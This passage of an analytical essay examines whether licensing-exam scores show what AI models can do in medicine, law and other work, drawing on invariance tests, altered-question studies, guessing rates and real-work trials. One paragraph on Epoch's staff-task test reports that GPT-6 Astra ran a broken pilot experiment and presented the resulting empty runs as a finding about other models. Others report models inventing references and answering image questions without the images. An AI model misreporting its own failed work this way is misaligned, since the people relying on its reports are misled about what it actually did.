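The third column suggests that the top models are near the highest score the exams can meaningfully measure. If teaching staff dispute 12 percent of the official answers in psychology, the answer key may be as likely to be wrong as a model that scores 93 percent. The exams still distinguish well between people. *The MIR 2018 Exam* reported a reliability of 0.94 for the medical exam among 3,868 doctors. But exams of this kind barely separate GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort (93.8 percent across the four exams) from GPT-5.2 at high effort (94.8 percent).

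AI systems don't always score high on licensing exams. Hwang, Lee and Alam (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination*, used 14 past exams for nuclear reactor operators from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), each with about 50 questions and a pass mark of 80 percent. They tested Gemma 4 31B, a freely downloadable model small enough to run on one workstation. It answered 51.9 percent of the questions correctly and failed every exam. After they trained it on 3,577 other questions with worked explanations and let it search engineering handbooks, it answered 79.8 percent correctly and passed 8 exams. By chance, a candidate whose true level is exactly 80 percent would pass a 50-question exam a little over half the time, or about 8 of the 14 on average.

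Hwang and colleagues chose a small model because power companies often can't send plant documents to an outside provider. Their result shows that whether AI passes the exam depends heavily on the model, but not what the best models can do. The exam papers also cover only general engineering knowledge, while human operators must pass a test on their own plant and an operating test too. Results on voluntary certification exams vary similarly between models. In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, Ul Haq and Cabot (2026) gave 60 models 30 sample papers for software testers, and only two models passed them all.

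In law, the gap between multiple choice and writing has been wider than in medicine. Karp and colleagues entered three models in the 2025 exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes about public contracts and recruits experienced lawyers. The models did well enough on the 50-question knowledge test, but the official examiners failed all of them on the written judgment. Karp and colleagues describe the same split on Brazil's bar exam, where models passed the multiple-choice stage but wrote incomplete or procedurally defective petitions. The newest models in the Polish exam, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, date from spring 2025, so their failure is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but it is a reason not to treat a multiple-choice score as a score for the whole exam.

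### Whether models and people find the same questions hard

A model's score of 95 percent can be read as that of a very strong human candidate only if the exam has *measurement invariance*, which means that the same score reflects the same level of ability in different groups of test-takers, in this case humans and models.

Examiners check for invariance one question at a time. They compare people from two groups who have the same overall score to see whether one group does worse on that question. A physics question about the flight of a cricket ball might be harder for Americans than for English students who are equally good at physics. Specialists call this *differential item functioning*. If many questions have this problem, equal totals don't mean equal ability.

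García-Hidalgo and colleagues couldn't run the full test, because the Spanish ministry publishes totals for each question and not each candidate's answers. Instead they compared each question's item facility (its share of right answers) among people and among the 12 configurations. If the models were just stronger candidates, they would have the same advantage on every question:

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{AI}}}{1-p_{\text{AI}}} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{human}}}{1-p_{\text{human}}} + \Delta$$

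Here each $p$ is the probability of a correct answer and $\Delta$ is the model's advantage. If the advantage is 3, a question that 25 percent of people get right is one the model gets right 87 percent of the time, and 60 percent for people corresponds to 97 percent for the model. The model does better on every question, but the order of difficulty stays the same.

García-Hidalgo and colleagues set the advantage to match the models' actual average and simulated the exams 2,000 times. The simulations predicted a rank correlation of about 0.63 between how easy each question was for humans and how easy it was for the models. (The correlation would be 1 if both groups had the same order of difficulty and 0 if the orders were unrelated.) The real correlation was 0.40 (95 percent interval 0.34 to 0.45), which was lower than in any of the simulations.

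The models' closeness to the ceiling doesn't alone explain the gap. All 12 configurations were right on 668 of the 828 questions with complete data, and tied questions can't be ranked against each other. But the simulation has the same ceiling, which is why it predicted 0.63 rather than something near 1.

A better objection is that the 12 configurations are variants of just four models from two companies, so they probably tend to fail together. If each model has an 87 percent chance of getting a question right, 12 independent models would all get it right only 19 percent of the time, but 12 identical ones would do so 87 percent of the time. The study's most striking count is the 147 questions that every configuration answered correctly but fewer than half of people did, when the simulation predicted about 51. Shared training could produce some of that excess, and also lower the correlation,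 even if exactly the same questions were hard for people and models.

I therefore think the 0.40 is decent evidence that models are not simply stronger candidates, but poor evidence of how much they differ from human ones.

Questions that are hard for people also tend to be hard for the configurations. The configurations averaged 72 percent on the tenth of questions that people found hardest and 100 percent on the easiest tenth. When at least 80 percent of people answered a question correctly, at least half of the configurations did too, though the simulation also predicted this. When a configuration was wrong, it picked the most common wrong answer among people 64 percent of the time. It would have done so 65 percent of the time if it had chosen among the wrong answers in the same proportions as people who got the question wrong.

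Nothing here makes the exams worse for people, and nothing shows that the models would be bad clinicians. The problem is with borrowing evidence. The studies linking doctors' scores to patient deaths are about people, and someone who wants to use them for a model needs the same score to carry the same meaning. (Roschelle, in *Stop Judging AI Using Human Exams*, goes further and rejects such comparisons altogether.)

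### Changing the questions

Researchers can also test what a score means by altering the questions in ways that shouldn't stop someone who understands them from answering correctly. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked each question and kept the 68 for which the new option was correct. Six models then answered both versions of those 68, writing out their reasoning each time.

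| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, so the drops suggest pattern matching. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, had the smallest drops, which fits this interpretation.

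But no people took the altered questions, and people would probably have done worse on them too. Many medical questions ask for the *best* next step. When that step is missing, a candidate has to decide whether the second-best one is actually wrong, which is harder than recognizing that it's worse than the best. The experiment shows that the original scores overstate how well these models do when the right answer isn't among the options, but not how much of the drop comes from a lack of understanding and how much from a habit of choosing a concrete option.

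*Context Matching is not Reasoning* (Wen, Lu and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, December 2025) separated several of these possibilities. The study set out three assumptions that make multiple-choice exams reasonable for people: candidates apply knowledge rather than remember answers, answer consistently when the wording changes, and notice when no option is right. It tested eight models, whose initial scores on USMLE-style questions ranged from 54 percent for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Llama 8B to 92 percent for OpenAI's o1. The experiments used only questions that the models had already answered correctly, so a perfectly consistent model would have scored 100 percent every time.

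To test for remembered answers, Wen and colleagues shuffled the options, then mixed in others until there were 26. Most large models still answered correctly, but the small ones often didn't, which suggests that the small models had partly memorised where the answer was. To test consistency, the researchers turned each question into a true-or-false question about one option. Most large models still marked the correct option as true when the alternatives were shown, but o1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, became much less consistent when the alternatives were hidden.

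Removing the correct answer hurt performance the most. Every model became substantially less consistent when "None of the above" replaced the correct option. When Wen and colleagues moved "None of the above" from the answer list to the instructions, most models were right less than 40 percent of the time on questions they had all answered correctly before.

Newer models still show the weakness, though its size varies widely. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR* (unrelated to the regulators' association of that name), tested 17 models on MedQA with one right option and four wrong ones. GPT-5.2, answering with a single letter and no written reasoning, scored 90.5 percent, but 65 percent when the right answer was "None of the above." Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, told models in advance that an option might state that the answer was missing or the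 information insufficient. After Afrasyab removed the correct answer or the patient's details, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still picked a wrong option on 6 to 20 percent of questions. That is a much smaller failure than the one in 2025, but Afrasyab's prompt had given them a strong hint.

Without such a hint, and on harder material, even late-2026 models can do badly. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) used 70 diagnostic cases, 18 of which did not list the correct diagnosis among the options. When "None of the above" was an option, GPT-6 Luna chose it in 4 of those 18 cases, and GPT-6 Sol, with its reasoning switched off, chose it in none. Eighteen cases are too few to give a precise rate, and reasoning might have helped Sol considerably.

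Some models do well on these tests because they choose "None of the above" too often. In the rheumatology study, a model called Laya chose it in 9 of the 18 cases where it was correct, more than twice as often as GPT-6 Luna, but also in 32 of the 52 cases where a listed diagnosis was correct. In Guo and colleagues' data, the small Llama 3.1 8B scored 65 percent when "None of the above" was right, the same as GPT-5.2, but only 57 percent on the ordinary version. Choosing the option too often can look like caution, so a fair test has to include questions where it is wrong.

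### Remembered questions, cheap recall or reasoning

An AI system could score high because the questions were in its training data, because it can recall a vast amount of medicine or law, or because it reasons about the case as a professional would. All three probably contribute, but they have very different implications for how well the system would handle a patient whose case the examiners didn't anticipate.

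With old exams, there is a serious worry that models saw the questions during training. MedQA has been public for years, and García-Hidalgo and colleagues cite research reporting leakage into training data as high as about 92 percent, and lower scores after questions were reworded. *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* reports that none of the configurations it tested reached the 65 percent pass mark on a medical licensing exam, and contrasts this with the 87.7 percent reported on MedQA for MedGemma 27B, an open medical model. The gap could come from exposure to MedQA or from the licensing exam being harder.

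The NRC took 40 of the 50 questions on each reactor exam paper straight from a public question bank, and the pass mark was 40, so anyone who memorised the bank could pass without understanding anything. A person would have to learn more than 2,000 questions for one type of reactor, though, and it would be hard to do that without picking up some physics. A model can easily store them all. Hwang and colleagues therefore deleted every question that matched one on the test papers before they trained their model. Reworded versions of some test questions stayed in the training data, which may have helped the model a little.

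The models can't have got their Spanish scores by memorising the papers, because OpenAI and Anthropic released the models before the exams took place in January 2026. They could have seen many similar questions, since examiners return to the same diseases every year, but human candidates practise on old papers too. Wen and colleagues' large models also coped well with shuffled options, which would have lowered the score of a model that remembered only the letter of the correct answer. Simple test-taking tricks don't explain the scores either. Always choosing the longest option gets 35 percent on the Spanish exams, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing, and García-Hidalgo and colleagues found no clear sign that the models relied on such cues.

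Models' wide recall explains more. Human memory is limited, so a question about a rare drug reaction is hard for most people, even if the reasoning is simple. For a model trained on most of the published literature, a rare reaction may be hardly more difficult than a common one. This would produce the pattern in Spain, where models did very well on many questions that most people got wrong. On the 147 questions where people's most popular answer was wrong, only 24 percent of people's answers were right, compared with 80 percent of the models' answers.

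Easy recall would also change what a score implies. When a doctor remembers a rare reaction, that is partly a sign of years of training that the exam never tests. When recall takes almost no effort, it is a weaker sign of other abilities. But recall is also valuable in itself, because a correct diagnosis helps a patient with the rare reaction however it was reached.

There is some evidence of real reasoning, but it is mixed. The models trained to reason held up best in Bedi and colleagues' experiment, and the newest models in Afrasyab's test handled most questions whose correct answer had been removed. Many exam questions also describe a new patient and can't be answered by looking up one fact. García-Hidalgo and colleagues had another AI model classify GPT-5.2's explanations for 238 correct answers. It labelled 59 percent as factual recall and 35 percent as clinical reasoning, but on the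 medical exam alone it labelled 62 percent as clinical reasoning. These labels are weak evidence because no clinician checked them and a written explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

However, a doctor who had reasoned their way to a diagnosis would usually notice that it wasn't on the list. GPT-6 Luna failed to notice in 14 of 18 cases. I suspect the leading models combine enormous recall with reasoning that works well on well-posed questions but less well on flawed ones, and exam writers work hard to keep flaws out of their questions.

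### What right-or-wrong marking hides

If an exam doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers, a blind guess among four options earns a quarter of a mark on average, while a blank earns nothing. A sensible candidate therefore always guesses, and developers who want a high score have their model do the same.

The Spanish exams discourage guessing by giving three points for a right answer and deducting one for a wrong one, so a blind guess earns nothing on average. This penalty barely affects a strong model's score. The best configuration got 795 questions right and 44 wrong, which would earn 2,341 of 2,517 points, or 93.0 percent. If it had left all 44 blank, it would have earned 94.8 percent. For a patient, however, the difference between a wrong answer and an admission of not knowing could matter a lot.

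Models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, measures this by taking the factual questions a model fails to answer correctly and calculating the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. The firm's November 2026 report, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, put that share at 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its October report, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, gave 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

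These rates don't account for how much a model knows. Suppose one model knows the answers to 90 of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on 59 percent of the rest, making about 6 errors. Another knows only 60 and guesses wrongly on 11 percent of the rest, making about 4 errors. The first has a far higher exam score and a far worse guessing rate, but makes only slightly more mistakes. Which one is safer depends on whether anyone checks the answers and how harmful it is to get no answer.

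Models don't reliably decline to answer when given the option. When Guo and colleagues added "I don't know" to the answer choices, GPT-5.2 chose it less than 1 percent of the time, although it was often wrong. In the Spanish study, the team gave models the nursing and pharmacy exams without the pictures that some questions referred to. The models answered anyway, and on the 24 such questions in the analysis they were right 71 percent of the time. The text must have contained many clues, but it would be unacceptable for a radiologist to report on a scan without looking at it, even if the report were correct.

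When asked how certain they are, models often give a usable warning that an answer may be wrong. García-Hidalgo and colleagues asked each configuration to rate its certainty from 1 to 100. The version of GPT-5.2 that did best on this measure rated its wrong answers 28 points lower, on average, than its right ones. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, it rated the right one higher about 90 percent of the time. Such warnings vary in quality. Freyer and colleagues also tested 13 *decision models*, a new kind of model that returns a choice with a probability attached instead of writing text. When these models gave an answer a probability of at least 90 percent, it was wrong between 1.7 and 12.8 percent of the time, depending on the model. An exam score includes none of this information, so two models with the same score may differ greatly in how safely a professional could rely on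 them.

A right answer can also come with false references. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 outscored senior trainees on a postgraduate orthopaedic exam and that its reasoning was usually good when its answer was right. But a third of the references it gave were invented or misrepresented their source. This happened with right answers as well as wrong ones, and the score doesn't reflect it because only the chosen option is marked.

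## Whether AI exam scores carry over to professional work

Researchers checked doctors' exams by comparing scores with their patients' later outcomes. The equivalent for AI is to give many models both an exam and real work, then see whether the high scorers do the work better. Exam scores moderately predict work quality across models of very different quality. Among the best models, exam-style scores seem to be a poor guide to which one does better work.

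### A population of a few dozen models

The Pennsylvania study of licensing scores and deaths covered 1,744 doctors. A study of AI systems might cover seven models, or thirty if the researchers are ambitious, and small samples give very imprecise correlations. These are the 95 percent intervals around an observed correlation of 0.60:

| Number tested | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|
| 7 | −0.28 to 0.93 |
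| 15 | 0.13 to 0.85 |
| 31 | 0.31 to 0.79 |
| 1,744 | 0.57 to 0.63 |

Even these intervals are too narrow for AI, because they assume that the models are independent. One company may have built six of the models in a study and trained the small ones on the outputs of the large ones. Thirty-one models might therefore provide only as much information as fifteen unrelated ones.

Progress over time can also create a correlation out of nothing. Suppose ten old models average 60 on an exam and 40 on real work, ten new ones average 90 and 70, and scores vary at random around those averages with a standard deviation of 5. The correlation across all twenty is 0.90, yet within either generation the exam score gives no information about the work. (Shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among schoolchildren for the same reason.)

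The best models all get nearly every medical exam question right, which restricts the range of scores far more than a licensing exam's pass mark does. If exam scores and professional performance have a correlation of 0.60 across all models, and the leading models' scores are spread a fifth as widely, the correlation among the leading models would be about 0.15, by the usual formula for range restriction.

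Some evidence suggests that a few broad abilities lie behind models' scores. Sun, Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, cite a study in which three factors (reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling) accounted for 82 percent of the variation in language models' performance on 27 tasks. They argue that evaluators should measure abilities like these, because they could then predict how a model will do on a new task if they know which abilities the task requires. But part of the 82 percent may just reflect that bigger and newer models are better at most things. The 27 tasks were also benchmark tasks, so the result only shows how well performance on one test predicts performance on another.

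A correlation between exam scores and professional performance doesn't show how good any of the models is. An exam could rank thirty models correctly even if all thirty were too dangerous to use.

Models can be tested on professional work more safely than people can. A hospital can run a model on a thousand old cases overnight without harming anyone, while a state board can't let an unlicensed candidate treat patients as a test. Researchers therefore depend less on exams as a substitute for watching the work. However, in an old case someone else has already examined the patient and decided what to write down, so the model isn't tested on those steps.

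### Exam questions matched to patients' notes

Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that hospital records can be used to check a medical benchmark against practice, and they tried this on MedQA, a collection of USMLE-style questions. They took questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis. For each question, they found ten clinical notes from a large academic medical centre in which the doctor's assessment and plan included the same drug or diagnosis. They then compared models' performance on the question with their performance on the ten patients.

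The first three columns of figures below come from their results. The last follows from the other three if all the figures cover the same questions. If $m$ is accuracy on MedQA, $a$ is accuracy on the notes, and $\alpha$ is accuracy on notes whose matching question the model got right, then accuracy on the remaining notes is $(a - \alpha m)/(1 - m)$.

| Model | MedQA | Patients' notes | Notes whose question it got right | Notes whose question it got wrong |
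|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Alaa and colleagues describe a "modest correlation" between the two kinds of accuracy, but the correlation across these models is about −0.06. With only seven models, the interval runs from −0.78 to 0.73, which includes strong correlations in either direction. GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and excluding it raises the correlation to 0.18.

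The comparison within each model is more informative, and more favorable to the exam than Alaa and colleagues suggest. They point out that a model's accuracy on the notes after a correct exam answer was little better than its overall accuracy on them. But the overall figure includes the questions the model got right, which were the majority for most of these models. The gap is larger when right answers are compared with wrong ones, since the models averaged 45 percent on notes whose question they had answered correctly and 23 percent on the others. Some of this gap must come from common diseases being easier on both the exam and the notes. Still, a correct exam answer gave some indication of how a model would do on patients with the same disease, even though the total score was useless for ranking the models.

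The low accuracy on the notes also has several possible causes. Only MedQA gave the models a list of possible answers. Exam writers leave out irrelevant facts, and the notes mentioned many more medical concepts than the questions did. Doctors can reasonably prescribe any of several drugs for high blood pressure, so a model may have lost marks for a sensible choice that differed from the doctor's. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024, so the accuracy levels in the table describe older models. The method would be worth repeating with a few dozen current models.

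### Measuring harmful advice

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test in *First, do NOHARM*, using real written exchanges in which primary care doctors at Stanford asked specialists for advice about a patient. From these they built 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. They listed 4,249 things a doctor might do across the cases, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and three physicians independently rated how much good or harm each would do. A model could lose marks by recommending something harmful or by leaving out something the patient needed.

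Wu and colleagues tested 31 models, most of them from the previous year, and scored each on three measures. *Safety* falls as the harm from a model's mistakes rises. *Completeness* is the share of cases in which the model recommended everything important. *Restraint* is high when a model leaves out recommendations of doubtful value. They then compared these results with the models' scores on MedQA and four general benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers.

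| Pair | Correlation across models |
|---|---|
| Safety and GPQA-Diamond | 0.61 |
| Safety and LMArena | 0.64 |
| Restraint and MedQA | 0.51 |
| Safety and MedQA | not significant |
| Completeness and any benchmark | not significant |

These correlations are much stronger than the roughly 0.14 that the Pennsylvania data implied for doctors. The comparison makes the doctors' exam look worse than it is, because the doctors had all passed, while the 31 models ranged from very weak to very strong.

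Scores on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, rose with restraint, the measure that mattered least. Omissions accounted for 77 percent of the severely harmful errors, so the usual danger was a missing test or referral rather than a bad prescription. Across all the set-ups that Wu and colleagues tried, restraint and completeness had a strong negative correlation (−0.69). OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest restraint of any model and the lowest completeness. The link between MedQA scores and restraint makes sense because a candidate answering a multiple-choice question gets full marks for choosing the single best next step and loses none for failing to think of the other things the patient needs.

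These results don't quite prove that medical exams predict safety less well than science questions do. Wu and colleagues made 15 comparisons and set a strict significance threshold to account for that number, so they could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.3 between MedQA and safety. Leading models also already scored near the maximum on MedQA, which would weaken any correlation.

The worst model made at least one severely harmful error in 22 percent of cases, and the best model did so in about 9 percent. These figures reflect experts' judgments of what would happen if someone followed the advice exactly, not actual injuries to patients. Ten board-certified internists, all of whom had passed their licensing exams, worked on 30 of the cases without AI. They scored 9.7 percentage points below the best model on safety and 19.2 points above the worst. Recommending only reassurance in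 every case would have caused severe harm more often than any model's advice.

In 2026 Wu and colleagues revised the study with newer models. In one published example, a patient with advanced melanoma had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the best safety score in the first version of the study, advised going ahead with extra precautions. The revision also found that several systems that look up medical references before answering did better than the leading general-purpose models. Exam scores usually measure only the model inside such a system, not the whole system a hospital would buy.

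### Work outside medicine

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards Epoch applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

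A manager would have sent back each of those pieces of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too little space to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the failures as a finding about those models' abilities. A multiple-choice question could not have revealed this mistake, because the examiner would have designed the experiment and asked only about the results. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those that required judgment or learning a style from examples.

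The 65 percent slightly understates what the models can do, because Epoch dropped a task that had become too easy for them, which lowers the score. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

A month later, Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

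The index isn't a licensing exam, but it covers far more ground than one, so its failure to separate two models that differ this much on real work is informative. How informative it is depends on the number of tasks. If the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, then on 11 tasks the 95 percent margin around an average gap of 17 points would be about 17 points either way. The true gap could then be anywhere from about zero to about 34 points.

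An overall score can also hide differences that benchmarks do detect. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the previous pair of models overall scores of 166 and 164 on the index. Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering, while GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics. An employer choosing a model to write software would have done better to look at the software engineering score.

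Realistic tests also give conflicting results. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, built GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields including law, finance, biology and chip design. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, though they called it bad at software engineering. Fable 5.2 had come first by a wide margin in Epoch's testing. An exam cannot closely match both sets of results, just as it could not closely match the conflicting ratings of Nevada's new lawyers.

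A paying client's standards are harder still to meet. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects when the benchmark came out. Three 2026 models have since done better: Fable 5 (15.8 percent), Claude Opus 4.8 (8.3 percent) and GPT-5.5 (6.3 percent). Part of the improvement comes from better software around the models. These rates are far below the models' exam scores, partly because much of the work is visual and a good plan earns no credit if the client can't use the finished product.

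Workers rate models more favorably when the tasks are text-based and the standard is lower. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), workers judged whether models' output was at least minimally sufficient. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from roughly 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025. If that trend continues, the rate would reach 88 to 97 percent for most text-based tasks by 2030. Models have therefore been improving at exams and at work together, but you can't tell from an exam score how far their work still lags behind.

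Even these tests are easier than a job in one respect, because someone has already found the client, worked out what the client wants and collected the files. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three such tests, including the Remote Labor Index, and concluded that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that high scores wouldn't imply that AI could take over a whole profession.

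### When people use the models

Most professional work with AI still involves a person, whose contribution a model's exam score doesn't measure. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford, reports a randomised trial with 1,298 members of the British public. Each participant read descriptions of a medical problem and had to decide what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used a 2024 model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would at home.

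When the models received the full description of a case directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, which was no better than the control group. These people often left out important symptoms, and they didn't always recognise the right condition when the model mentioned it. Neither the models' scores on matching exam questions nor trials in which another AI model played the patient predicted these poor results.

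Stronger models might get people to explain more of their situation, so the failure may now be smaller than it was when measured. Its cause is likely to last longer, because an exam question presents relevant facts that have already been selected, unlike a message from a worried person.

GPT-4o did much better when it worked with clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an assistant that read their notes during the visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal depending on whether it had found a problem. Independent physicians reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits and found that clinicians with the assistant made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

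These are relative reductions in errors as judged from the records, and the study found no statistically significant difference in how patients said they felt afterwards. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, worked on the study with Penda. Even so, it is one of the few large tests of AI in live medical practice. The same model, with the same exam scores, made no difference to the users in the Oxford study but helped those in Nairobi. The Nairobi users had medical training, and the software checked their notes automatically, so they did not have to think of the right question. Penda also had to coach its clinicians to act on the warnings.

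Training alone doesn't guarantee that people make good use of a model. For the 2026 version of their study, Wu and colleagues randomised 101 practising physicians, who each wrote plans for six cases: two with ordinary reference sources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with anything they liked. Access to AI improved the plans. But many of the physicians barely used it, and those who did use it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. Physicians often left out useful suggestions from the model. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, the results would have been better than both their actual plans and the model's, which means the physicians and the model were missing different things.

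*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) tested older models by randomly assigning 127 law students to do legal tasks with OpenAI's o1-preview, with Vincent AI, which searches legal sources before answering, or without AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work and raised productivity on five of the six tasks, by 34 to 140 percent for o1-preview and 38 to 115 percent for Vincent AI. Work done with o1-preview contained deeper analysis but also more invented material, while work done with Vincent AI contained about as much invented material as work done without AI.

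An earlier trial with GPT-4, the model that passed the bar exam, found large gains in speed but little improvement in quality. Better models were therefore associated with better legal work. However, the participants were students doing set assignments, and no real case depended on their work. A partner who has to check every citation might also use up some of the time saved.

### Licensing an AI system

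Regulators have begun to decide whether an AI system that can pass a licensing exam should be allowed to do licensed work. The American Medical Association, the largest association of American doctors, adopted a policy in 2026 that AI can't be licensed as a physician. The association doesn't issue licences, so its policy binds no state. The policy concerns who may hold a licence, not how well the holder performs, so it sets no standard of evidence that an AI system could meet. There is a reasonable case for this, since a licence is partly a way of holding someone responsible, and losing one wouldn't punish a model as it would a doctor. But the association's members also have a financial interest in the policy, because they would lose business to a licensed AI system.

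By contrast, Utah began a very small pilot in January 2026 in which Doctronic, a health technology company, uses AI to renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions without a doctor approving each one. It covers about 190 common medicines and excludes controlled drugs such as strong painkillers. Doctors must review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system can renew prescriptions in that class without a doctor's approval.

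The company's evidence for starting was a comparison on 500 urgent-care cases, in which its system's treatment plan matched the doctors' 99.2 percent of the time. The comparison tested medical work rather than exam performance, but urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions, and performance on one medical task is a poor guide to performance on another. The review of 250 renewals is better evidence because it tests the task itself. But even if doctors find no mistakes in those renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, or 1,200 mistakes per 100,000 renewals, and the review might well miss a rare but deadly drug interaction.

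The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration had approved or cleared it. This would treat the system partly as a medical device, which the agency assesses for safety and effectiveness in a stated use. A general-purpose model has no stated use, so a developer would have to choose one.

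*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and colleagues, 2025) proposes licensing clinical AI in stages, much as medicine already does with new doctors. A system would first pass tests, then work under supervision within a defined scope. Regulators would continue to monitor it after licensing.

Supervision is expensive, and Wu and colleagues doubt that people can check every recommendation as the number grows. Sun and colleagues would have evaluators predict, case by case, whether a system is likely to succeed. The clinic would accept the output when success was clear, reject it when failure was likely, and have a professional review the rest. This plan needs far more precise predictions than any exam score now gives. If the model's mistakes are mostly omissions, the predictor would also have to recognise when an answer that looks good is missing something.

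A staged licence for AI would also need a rule about new versions. A doctor who passes an exam at 27 is recognisably the same doctor at 30, but companies now replace their leading models every few months, and a new version can be better on average and worse at something the old one did safely. Making each version repeat the whole supervised period would keep clinics on outdated models, while transferring the licence automatically would mean relying on evidence about a different system. A board could compromise by rerunning the old cases on the new version and repeating only part of the live supervision, provided the company hadn't trained the new version on those cases.

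## Whether the licensing record supports or undercuts the unmeasurability argument

Most of the unmeasurability argument applies to doctors as well as to AI, since doctors' possible tasks are also endless and their exam is finite. The two cases differ at the fourth step, which holds that nobody is *entitled to assume*, for a general-purpose AI system, that the tested tasks are a fair sample or that performance on them carries over to the rest. For doctors, researchers tested for carry-over by comparing exam scores with patients' deaths and regulators' sanctions, and they found some carry-over.

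This record could refute the argument, support it, or be a fact about people with no bearing on machines.

### Finite exams and unlimited patients

Doctors' scores predict outcomes for patients whom no examiner had in mind, and this one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that finiteness alone makes a test useless for open-ended work. The sampling formulas support the same conclusion, since the number of possible tasks hardly affects their results. Anyone who rejects an AI test merely because it samples finitely from endless tasks would have to reject the mortality and sanctions studies too.

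This refutation is sound but narrow, because Raji and colleagues did not rely on finiteness alone. They objected that benchmark designers had picked tasks for convenience and that no one can sample from "everything."

The refutation also depends on what "measure" means. If a test measures competence whenever its scores carry some information about later work, licensing exams measure competence. If a test has to tell practitioners apart dependably, they mostly don't. Suppose that scores and quality of practice follow bell curves and have a correlation of $r$. The chance that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen doctors is really the better one is

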